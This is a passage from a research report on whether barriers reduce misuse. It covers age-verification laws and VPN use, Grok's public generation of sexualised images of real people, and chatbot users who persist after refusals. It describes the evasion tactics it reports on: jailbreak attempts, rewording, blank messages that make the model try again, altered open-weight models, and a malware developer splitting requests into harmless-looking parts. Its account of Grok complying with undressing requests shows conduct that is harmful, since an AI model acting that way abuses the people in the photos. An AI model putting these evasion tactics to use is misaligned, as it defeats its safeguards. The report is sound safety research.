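The 60% is probably too high as a measure of VPN use. Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether a VPN was on, so they counted all the time that people in the affected states still spent on restricted sites. Pornhub kept 46% of its time, which implies that the other restricted sites kept about 78% of theirs and accounted for more than half of the supposed VPN time. Adults could lawfully use some of those sites without a VPN by passing an age check. Others may have been open during the study, since the researchers classified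 sites partly by testing them in May 2026. The Pornhub figure is more reliable, though it could include a few people who only looked at the page announcing the block.

Nearly all the time that people shifted to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, two big, well-known rivals. The panel also recorded visits to more than 200,000 other adult sites, but the researchers found no shift towards those outside the top 25.

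The panel isn't typical of all users. The software misses private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, whereas Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. But the pattern was similar across the groups in the study, with total time on adult sites falling by 15% or less in each.

### Hours and people

A fifth of the restricted hours ended, but the share of people who gave up may be different. Among devices that visited any adult site, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week, the middle third 1.9 minutes, and the lightest third 0.13 minutes, or about eight seconds. The heaviest third therefore accounted for about 95% of the time. If every device in the lighter two thirds had stopped visiting, total time would have fallen by only about 5%.

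The same fall in hours could occur because most light users and a few heavy ones quit, or because heavy users cut back a little and nobody quit. Only the first explanation would support the view that small barriers stop most people.

The better measure depends on how the harm arises. If harm grows with use, hours are a good guide. If a single exposure can cause it, as people fear with young children, the number of people matters more. The same is true of an image tool, since someone can do lasting harm by using it once, for less than a minute, to make a fake nude of a classmate.

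### What people searched for

Google search data show a similar pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that passed age-check laws with a statistical stand-in built from states that hadn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%. Searches for a large rival that ignored the law were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%.

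XVideos is smaller than Pornhub, so its 48% rise doesn't make up for Pornhub's 51% fall. In the browsing data, time on XVideos rose by about a third, which made up for only about two fifths of the time that Pornhub lost. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so people who turn on a VPN may disappear from their own state's figures.

Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, tracked weekly searches. Searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week Pornhub blocked a state and stayed high for about 20 weeks. Searches for free pornography rose by about 30% and remained about 25% above normal. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so the later decline in VPN searches doesn't show that people stopped evading the block.

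### Britain checks the biggest sites

Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use strong age checks since 25 July 2025. Most of the big sites complied, including XVideos. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in July in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that all ten of the most popular sites and 64 of the top 100 had checks by June 2026. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone.

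Visits to the sites with age checks fell quickly. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025) reports that between July and August 2025 Pornhub lost 31% of its British visitors, xHamster 28% and XVideos 24%. Chaturbate, where people pay for live shows, kept its audience. Ofcom suggested that Chaturbate's customers were already used to some friction.

Ofcom followed 17 sites without age checks and found that ten gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites, nearly the whole market, fell by about a third. If people had only moved from one site to another, the total would have stayed the same.

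The share of users who gave up may be smaller than a third, because the estimates miss people who turned on a VPN before they began browsing. They also count a person once for each site visited, so someone who used to visit three sites and now proves their age to only one is counted as two lost visitors. Some of the decline is probably real, since 47% of adults in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, said they had cut down.

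VPN use rose sharply at the same time. Ofcom now estimates a lasting increase, from 1.2 million daily users to 2.2 million. The data don't show how many of the extra million are children, or how many use a VPN to avoid age checks. The rise had looked temporary in the early figures that The Independent reported, before Ofcom switched to another data supplier. Those figures showed about 650,000 daily users before the checks, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 by November.

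Displacement appears to be growing. The number of top-100 sites with age checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without them have become more popular and entered the top 100.

### What children do

The best evidence on children comes from Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), which recorded browsing on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time, 54 of them (8%) opened a pornography site. About half of those 54 reached only sites with age checks. Nearly two thirds of visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left.

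The other half reached at least one site without a check. Of the 257 pornography sites that the children visited, 47% showed pornography without an age check. These sites received only 28% of the visits in the main analysis. Ofcom left one of the study's 701 children out of that analysis because this child accounted for more than half of all the time spent. That child visited only sites without checks, and including those visits raises the share of visits from 28% to 47%.

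Five children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier phase of the study, before Pornhub introduced checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the earlier phase, one boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. In the later phase, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without a check. Judged by Pornhub's records alone, the check would have appeared to work for him. Five children are too few to generalise from, and they were older by the later phase.

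The children could find an alternative through a search engine without knowing its name. Of those who visited pornography sites, 62% arrived from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

The tracking study can't show how much the checks reduced children's use overall, because Ofcom changed its methods between the two phases. It may also miss children who got past a check by turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone, because this switched off the tracking software and could make them look like children who gave up.

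### What children say they do

Surveys suggest much more evasion. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. Separately, 53% said they had chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Only 10% said they had used settings or tools that changed their apparent location.

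Most of this evasion involved weak checks. More than half of the children had been asked to tick a box or give their date of birth, while 45% had encountered any stronger check, such as a face scan or a request for identity documents. Those who got round a check usually pretended to be someone older, most often by giving a false date of birth. Of those who pretended, 11% had used a relative's identification and 6% had used altered images or disguises.

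Of the children who had picked a service because it had no age check, 52% wanted online games and only 21% wanted adult content, a category that included violence as well as pornography.

The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many children can defeat a strong check. In a separate survey that Ofcom reports, 16% of those aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round strong checks, and 5% had done it in the past year. That is about one in three of those who knew how. Among Chinese internet users who knew the Great Firewall could be crossed, roughly half that share had crossed it.

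All these survey figures depend on what children were willing to say. BMG Research usually reached them through a parent, who then handed over the device, so some children may have kept quiet and others may have boasted. The questions covered anything they had ever done, including before the law took effect, and some children may have been thinking of sites that had no reason to check anyone's age. About 4% of the children reported no VPN use but later in the survey said they had changed their apparent location to get past a check. They may have used another method, or become more candid when reminded that their answers were private.

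### What adults lose

The laws aim to protect children, but most of the people they inconvenience are adults. Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, turned this into a benefit-cost test. A law passes if:

**share of minors deterred ÷ share of adults deterred > (number of adult users ÷ number of minor users) × (benefit to each adult ÷ harm to each minor)**

Ford assumes that 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 and about 75% of adults under 65 watch pornography. There are many more adults than teenagers, so this gives about 25 adult users for every minor. If access benefits an adult as much as it harms a minor, the law does more good than harm only if it deters minors at more than 25 times the adult rate. If access harms a minor five times as much as it benefits an adult, that threshold falls to five times the adult rate. Ford thinks the law is unlikely to reach either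 threshold, because teenagers are at least as good with VPNs as adults.

Ford then uses surveys of VPN use to estimate the actual ratio at 1.25, which would justify a law only if the harm to each minor were 20 times the benefit to each adult. This estimate looks like a mistake, because minors use VPNs more than adults do in the surveys Ford cites, so they should be harder to deter and the ratio should be below 1. Correcting the ratio would strengthen Ford's conclusion.

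The US Supreme Court took a different approach when it upheld Texas's law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. Its test was whether the law was substantially related to serving an important government interest, and it found that the law passed. The test partly concerns how much lawful speech a measure burdens, but it doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the harms, as Ford's does. Ford responds that a law that burdens many adults and stops few minors isn't substantially related to protecting minors.

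Ford's numbers leave out children under 13, although more than half of American children in a survey cited by Brown and colleagues said they had seen pornography before that age. Counting them would lower Ford's figure of 25. The test also assumes that every adult gets the average benefit from access, but the adults who give up probably value it least. Similarly, the minors who give up may be those who would have watched least and been harmed least.

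The largest problem is that the ratio depends on the design of the barrier. Pornhub's block treated 40-year-olds and 14-year-olds alike, so any difference in its effect on them had to come from how they responded. A check that adults can pass should deter minors far more than adults. Many British adults have used such checks. Ofcom reported that people completed more than 69 million checks across 32 pornography, social media and dating services between July and December 2025, although some of those people were minors and some adults completed several checks.

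Even a perfect check might fail Ford's test if adults dislike it enough. Suppose it deters every minor but also 10% of adults, about the share of hours lost in the American study. The ratio is then 10, and the law passes the test only if the harm to each minor is at least two and a half times the benefit to each adult. Nobody has measured the ratio directly. Brown and colleagues found that adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less use than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would also give up less. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them, which suggests the opposite.

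Adults may refuse an age check to protect their privacy as well as to avoid the effort. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Ofcom surveyed people who had stopped using pornography sites and didn't plan to return because of concerns about proving their age. Three quarters of them said they didn't want to share personal information with such sites. The risk of exposure puts these people off, so a faster check wouldn't help much.

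In *Carded by the Internet*, Lin, Lieu and colleagues asked 99 adults to try out a simulated gambling site, without telling them that the study was about age checks. A simple tick box had the highest completion rate of the six versions they compared. With about 16 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show how many adults a stronger check would turn away.

### Why the American and British results differ

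Time on adult sites fell by about a tenth in the American study, while visits in Britain fell by about a third. One reason for the difference is that Americans blocked by Pornhub could go straight to the second and third largest sites. In Britain those sites had checks too, so anyone who wanted to avoid a check had to look further.

Enforcement explains much of that difference. During the period Brown and colleagues studied, XVideos and XNXX faced little legal risk from American states, which weren't sure they could sue companies based abroad. In Britain, Ofcom has opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of them have since added checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom has also fined seven companies up to £1.35 million each.

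Part of the gap comes from differences in measurement. The American study counted minutes and still included people who used VPNs. The British estimates counted visits, so a brief visit weighed as much as a long one, and they missed some VPN users. If light users were the most likely to give up, the same behaviour would produce a larger fall in the British figures. Behaviour in the two countries may therefore have differed less than the figures do.

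### Uneven coverage of AI products

An AI company that adds a safeguard when its rivals don't is in much the same position as Pornhub. If products with the safeguard account for half of some kind of misuse, the safeguard can prevent at most half of it, even if every blocked user gives up. If a fifth of the blocked use ends, as in the American study, total misuse falls by a tenth.

Extending the safeguard to a few popular products could help far more than these figures suggest. It would cover more misuse and also remove the substitutes that blocked users are most likely to try. Americans mostly moved to two famous sites, although thousands of others were available. A safeguard shared by the ten most popular image tools may therefore work fairly well against casual users, even if hundreds of obscure tools lack it. But the British evidence shows that a search engine can make an obscure site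 as easy to find as a famous one, so this approach could fail.

The 60% circumvention rate doesn't apply to chatbots, because a VPN hides the user's location and chatbots usually refuse requests based on their content. People may be better or worse at rewording a request than at using a VPN. VPNs could still help users evade AI rules that apply only in some countries.

Free pornography sites are close substitutes for one another, and most need no account. The rate at which users switch between them is therefore a better guide to AI misuse for which a weaker product may be good enough, such as writing insults or making crude fake images, than to tasks that only the best models can do.

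Some proposals would put the check at a point all products share. Pornhub's owner favours having phones and computers verify a user's age once and pass the result to every adult site. Brown and colleagues note that this could reduce the use of VPNs to evade checks but wouldn't stop people from moving to sites that ignore the result. Ofcom has asked what search engines and app stores could do, and Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to look for ways to make sites without age checks harder to find. The equivalent for AI would be to keep permissive image apps out of app stores and search results, which would make it harder for casual users to find a substitute.

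## What happened when misuse became easier: Grok's image editing

Whereas age checks made it harder to do something people were already doing, the social network X made misuse easier at the end of 2025 by giving its users a quick way to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. About two weeks later, it removed most of that ability.

### From dedicated sites to a public reply

Websites that use AI to undress people in photographs, known as nudify sites, were already well established. Indicator, a newsletter about online deception, reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. A user had to find such a site, upload a photograph and, after a few free pictures, usually pay. Some sites charged as little as $1 a picture, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic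 Dialogue.

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Grok has an account on X, so users can publicly reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to alter it. The altered picture appears in the same conversation. People were misusing this feature well before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, cites a May 2025 article about the misuse from the news site 404 Media.

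In December X added a button for editing any picture on the platform. An AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* dates this to just before Christmas, and The Independent to 29 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.

On 9 January 2026 (8 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Deutsche Welle) that X also blocked users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

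### What the counts measured

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, used data from a company that collects posts on X and also reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) first reported a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, compared samples taken at the start of the surge and after the first limits.

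| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | All images posted by Grok | 4.4 million, against 311,762 in the nine days before |
| Conger and colleagues | Sample from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Sample from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65%, or 3 million |
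| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January, then 13 to 14 January | Share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire | About half, then under 10% |

The total number of images rose fourteenfold, but that total includes harmless pictures. If sexualised images made up a smaller share of the total before the surge than during it, they rose more than fourteenfold. The first AI Forensics sample doesn't show whether their share changed, because it includes images from both before and after Musk's post.

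None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at the requests, so its total includes both altered photographs and pictures of invented people. Indicator noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. CCDH extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

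The counts also don't show how many people were responsible. A total of 1.8 million pictures could have come from 900,000 users making two each or from 50,000 users making 36 each. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January and found that a substantial share came from prolific accounts.

### Seventy-nine images an hour

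Oh's analysis also compared Grok with its rivals. Bloomberg wrote, as reprinted in *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, that the "other top five websites" averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both read 79 as the total for all five sites, which would mean that Grok produced about 85 times as many. If 79 is the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour, and Grok produced about 17 times as many. Bloomberg's wording allows either reading, so the larger ratio isn't safe to quote.

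A bigger problem with the comparison is that everything Grok's account made on X was public, while a nudify site can show a picture only to its customer. ISD found that the ten busiest sites had 161 million visits between December and February, or roughly 75,000 an hour. Even if only one visit in a hundred produced a picture, the sites would have made 750 an hour. They may not include the five sites Oh counted, but Oh's figure of 79 an hour looks much more like a count of pictures displayed publicly than of pictures made. If one visit in ten produced a picture, the ten sites together made more than Oh saw from Grok.

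The comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok transformed the publication of these images, but it doesn't reliably show how many people were making them.

### Why it spread so fast

Easier editing can't explain the whole rise, because several other things changed within the same few days. If X added the button before Christmas, it was available for most of the nine days in which Grok posted only 311,762 images, and the surge came after Musk's post. That would suggest publicity was the main cause. If X added the button on 29 December, the button and the post came almost together, and their effects can't be separated.

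Publicity and ease probably also depended on each other. Someone who saw Musk's joke could copy it in seconds, on a site they already had open. If the joke had been about a site that required an upload and a payment, far fewer people would presumably have copied it.

Price seems less important for a first picture. Grok's image tools on X were free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), but ISD found that nudify sites also typically gave away one to five pictures. Price would matter more to someone who wanted more pictures than that.

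Imitation played a part. Each public reply showed readers that Grok would comply and how to ask, and more than half of the requests that CIR collected used similar or repeated wording. Because one person's request could prompt several more, it is hard to tell how much of the misuse happened simply because the tool was easy to use.

People may also have felt that the act was permitted, because the platform's owner was joking about it and the platform's chatbot did what users asked. But a count of images can't show what users believed. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool, which had basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused, though any abuse would have been less visible anyway because those tools don't post their results under a stranger's photograph. Indicator reports that Wired found people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots for the same purpose.

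Grok's public replies made abuse more rewarding as well as easier. ISD concluded from the requests that many abusers wanted the woman to see the picture and to know that others had seen it. A private nudify site doesn't offer that public humiliation, so the threshold model described earlier would predict more abuse even if the effort had stayed the same.

### What the limits did

The block of 14 January may not explain the fall from about half of sampled images to under 10%, because AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, when X was only just announcing the block. X may have switched it on before announcing it, and AI Forensics infers that X had added some safeguards. The paywall is a less likely explanation. It sharply cut the number of images, but there is no obvious reason why subscribers' requests should have been so much more innocent than everyone else's. In *Lawmakers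 and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already paying.

The AI Forensics figure is a share, so it probably understates the decline in the number of images of people in minimal attire. If the total number of images had also halved, a drop from 50% to 10% would mean 90% fewer such images.

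Requests measure demand better than images do, because people can keep asking after Grok stops producing the images. ISD searched X for public posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November and 1 April. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January, so the peak was over before X announced the block. There were still more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped producing what people asked for. These figures count posts, so the same person may be counted more than once.

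Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. Around the time of the paywall, Indicator predicted that requests would decrease as the trend faded. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok by 11 January.

A clean test of friction would change only the effort that misuse takes. X could have given the editing button to a random half of its users, keeping the price and rules the same for everyone. It would have had to keep the results private, so that one group's pictures didn't inspire the other. It would also have had to count people as well as pictures, establish which edits lacked consent, and find out whether anyone in either group used other tools. Making abuse easier for an experiment would be indefensible, but a company adding a block could introduce it to randomly chosen groups a few days apart.

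X's records might still support a rougher test of whether the paywall reduced requests. Subscribers kept their access on 9 January when everyone else lost it, and both groups had seen the same jokes and news stories. If subscribers' requests fell just as quickly over the next few days, interest was fading anyway, but if they stayed steady while other users' requests collapsed, the paywall caused the drop.

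Regulators are better placed than outside researchers to get such records, but they haven't published any findings of this kind. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has used its formal powers to collect extensive information. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has not yet decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok.

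### Where blocked users could go

The easiest substitute for Grok on X was Grok's separate app or website. The January limits applied to Grok on X, and Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let people make sexual images in private. When CIR tried the website after the paywall was introduced, it did not require a login, payment card or proof of age. AI Forensics found that the website would produce far more explicit pictures than the Grok account on X had, including full nudity.

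Public counts exclude these private images, so a user who stopped replying to women on X and switched to Grok's website would look the same in the data as one who gave up.

It is also hard to say whether such a move reduced the harm. The private picture might be more explicit, but it didn't automatically appear beneath the victim's own post, where people she knew could see it. The harm was probably smaller if the user kept the picture private, but it could easily have been greater if they sent it round a school or an office.

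The data on dedicated sites can't show whether they gained users. ISD reported 161 million visits from December to February as a single total, without separating the weeks before and after the limits. That is about five times as many visits a month as the 10 million Indicator reported for October, but the difference isn't evidence that users moved to these sites, because the two organisations tracked different lists of sites and ISD's study included face-swapping and general image-editing tools.

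Links on X brought about 1.3 million visits to ISD's ten sites over the three months, less than 1% of the total, even though ISD found 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites in the posts it collected from X. The true flow may have been larger, because someone who saw a site's name on X and typed it into a browser would be counted as a direct visitor rather than as one from X.

### Newcomers and committed abusers

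The Grok episode probably drew in many people who had never looked for a nudify site. Much of it resembled a craze more than a search for pornography. In CIR's one-hour sample, 28% of the requests were about men, and about a third of those aimed to ridicule the men without sexualising them. People who joined in for a joke would have had little reason to visit a pornographic tool, however cheap it was. They did harm when an image editor was already in front of them, as we would expect from Mowshowitz's argument about gambling.

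But this is an inference from the kind of requests people made, because the counts don't record whether anyone had used the older tools. Some of Grok's users must already have known those tools, since ISD's 181 sites averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month. The data can't show what share were newcomers, or how many newcomers stopped for good after January.

Determined abusers had other places to go throughout the episode, so it can't show whether barriers stop them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask for sexual images of particular people and others make them. Over 41 days, it collected 80,366 posts containing images or videos. According to ISD, the links on 4chan lead mostly to guides and open-source software, which X's paywall couldn't affect.

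The closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes, is better evidence about this group. The site shut in May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other forums over 48 weeks. The study used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to predict how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the bill. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three forums, with lasting increases in posts or requests.

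This suggests that committed users moved, though the study didn't follow individuals from one site to another. On one forum the increase began before either event, and better AI tools might have made deepfakes increase faster than other pornography even without those events. Still, there was no sign of the overall decline that would have followed if most of these users had given up.

Some committed abusers saw Grok's sudden popularity as a threat. Indicator describes a Telegram group whose members traded tips for making sexual deepfakes with Grok. One member complained that all the people requesting deepfakes under women's posts would spoil it for everyone else, and said they should do it in private groups.

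## Which chatbot users persist after a refusal

Unlike counts of Grok's pictures, chat logs record what users typed after a refusal. Much of the research uses two public collections. WildChat comes from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they let researchers publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where visitors could try many companies' models. Refusals are rare in both. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies.

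### What people do next

Comparing users who met a refusal with users who got an answer is misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by using the randomness in chatbots' responses. A model may refuse one person's request and grant the same request from the next, so chance partly decides who gets a refusal. Kireyev compared refused and answered conversations that had opened with similar requests, and checked whether the user sent another message. For one model, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue in the raw data, but only about three points less likely after the adjustment.

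The method gave fairly precise results for 13 samples, each covering one model on one site. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Kireyev's figures imply that refusals in those seven samples stopped between a quarter and a half of the people who would otherwise have continued. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, but roughly 27% would have if they had received an answer.

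That is a somewhat larger effect than the prompts and warnings on social media and pornography sites had. But the figures don't measure how many people abandoned their aim, because people may leave after a refusal without giving up, and those who get an answer often write again for more of the same.

In 22,242 conversations across the 13 samples, the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. The table shows what happened next, with shares calculated from Kireyev's counts.

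| Next step | Of 100 refused conversations |
|---|---|
| The conversation ended | 86 |
| The user repeated or reworded the request | 7 |
| The user tried jailbreak-style tactics | 2 |
| The user sent a blank message | 2 |
| The user complained, changed the subject or did something else | 3 |

The figure of 86 greatly overstates the give-up rate. Many of these conversations would have ended after one exchange anyway, and a user can always open a new chat. In the three largest samples of risky requests, around four fifths of the closely matched pairs of conversations shared an internet address. Many people were evidently retrying nearly the same request in a new chat, and the table counts each chat they abandoned as an ending.

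Most users who stayed after a refusal kept pressing. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 20% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal, compared with 6.5% of those that followed an answer, and complaints were eight times as common after a refusal. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users reacted to nearly half a million chatbot replies. People looking for information were more likely to dispute a refusal than to ask for evidence. The study covers only users who wrote back, so it doesn't show how the majority, who did not, reacted.

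A few persistent users can distort an average. In the sample for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, users seemed about eight points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the margin of error included a decrease. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the increase shrank to about two points. Much of it had come from users who repeatedly submitted the same thing. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank and only made the model try again, which often worked.

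The effect also depends on who is asking and how the model refuses. GPT-4o's refusals reduced persistence by 7.6 points in one set of WildChat conversations and 2.9 in another. With GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals put off more people than long ones (16.6 points against 9.6). The logs can't show whether the extra people gave up or went to a rival chatbot, so short refusals may not be better at stopping misuse. Both sites also attracted enthusiasts and testers, who probably know more about getting round refusals than most people do.

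### How many people attempt a jailbreak

Estimates of the share of users who try to evade safeguards range from under 1% to over a quarter, depending on what counts as an attempt. For the lowest estimate, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched *WildChat*, their collection of chatbot conversations, for the seven most common jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet. These prompts appeared 9,845 times, from at most 1,297 of the 204,736 internet addresses in the data, or 0.6%. This is a minimum for jailbreak attempts overall, since it leaves out everyone who wrote their own prompts. Use was also concentrated, with one prompt appearing 3,903 times from only 211 addresses, an average of more than 18 times each.

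The highest figure comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Of those who answered the question about refusals, 58% said they had never met one, and about 28% said they had tried at least once to get an answer that a chatbot had deliberately withheld. Among the 338 people who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 231 (68%) said they had tried.

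Two thirds of people surveyed said they had tried to get past a refusal, while only about one refused conversation in seven continues at all. Both figures can be true because the survey asked whether people had *ever* tried, so someone who accepts nine refusals and argues with the tenth counts. The survey also included attempts in a new chat, which the logs miss. Grosse and Ebert also defined jailbreaking broadly, so asking again more politely might qualify.

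For the threshold model described earlier, this means that a person's patience varies. Most people who have been refused will push back when they care enough or feel wronged, and otherwise accept the refusal.

Pushing back after a refusal is poor evidence of bad intentions. Survey respondents who did so were about equally likely to cite entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or a wish for specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 42% of weekly users but only 26% of those who had pushed back, although in a fuller statistical model neither sex nor age reliably predicted who would.

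None of these figures describes the products of late 2026. There seems to be no public estimate of the share of current ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini users who attempt a jailbreak, or of how many succeed.

### What persistence gains a fraudster

How much users' persistence matters depends on what they get from it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this for fraud in February 2026. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to write long conversations about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Each conversation had twelve requests, two for each of six stages of the crime, from planning to expansion. The researchers tested fourteen models on these conversations, running more than 20,000 tests. Another model gave every reply two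 grades from 1 to 6, one for how usable it was and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would find.

The models gave little practical help. For usability, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. The information in 67.5% of replies was no better than what a basic search would find.

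Two of the models were open-weight models altered to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of replies, four times the overall rate. One of them was small by current standards but still got the highest predicted usability score, so the safeguards mattered more than the size of the model.

Models' responses also scored about 0.9 points higher on the usability scale when a request sounded innocent than when it was openly criminal. Simple, widely known jailbreaks had almost no effect. A fraudster would gain much more by switching to an altered model than by persisting with only those jailbreaks.

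The study fixed its requests in advance, whereas a real fraudster would react to each refusal. It didn't test skilled attacks, images or voices. Its baseline for web searches came from experts' judgement, not actual searches. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current ones could contribute. Because no fraudsters took part, the study measures how much persistence helps, not how often fraudsters persist.

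### Organised users

Reports from AI companies describe real examples of users who were only hypothetical in the fraud study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had exposed more than 40 networks since early 2024. It also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. The model refused direct requests for malware, so the developer asked for harmless-looking parts and probably assembled them elsewhere.

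Others came back after a ban or moved between products. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI had banned returned and used ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video tools. The people behind another operation, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, reappeared in a case Anthropic exposed the next year. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) described accounts, probably from China, that had reached ChatGPT through VPNs. After banning one criminal scam network, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the same people to regain access, which suggests it expected them to try.

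OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case of displacement. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the operators' own computers. An organisation of that size was unlikely to stop because of one refusal. It is unknown whether planning without ChatGPT made the campaign slower or less effective.

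These cases support the critics' claim that determined people will make a small effort to get around a safeguard. They also show, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, that such people often don't need to. OpenAI describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. It used ChatGPT for advertisements, flirtatious messages, accounts and translation between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking workers. A second group, which posed as lawyers, used it most often to translate messages to and from victims.

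This makes the fraud study less reassuring than it first appears. Its scales give high scores for expert knowledge and material designed for a crime, and an accurate translation of a love letter contains neither. A model that teaches a fraudster nothing can still let one worker write to many more victims. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developers new abilities, but the models did help them work faster.

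### What bans count

A ban should be a higher barrier than a refusal, because a user can't undo it by rewording a message. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as in the first half of 2025.

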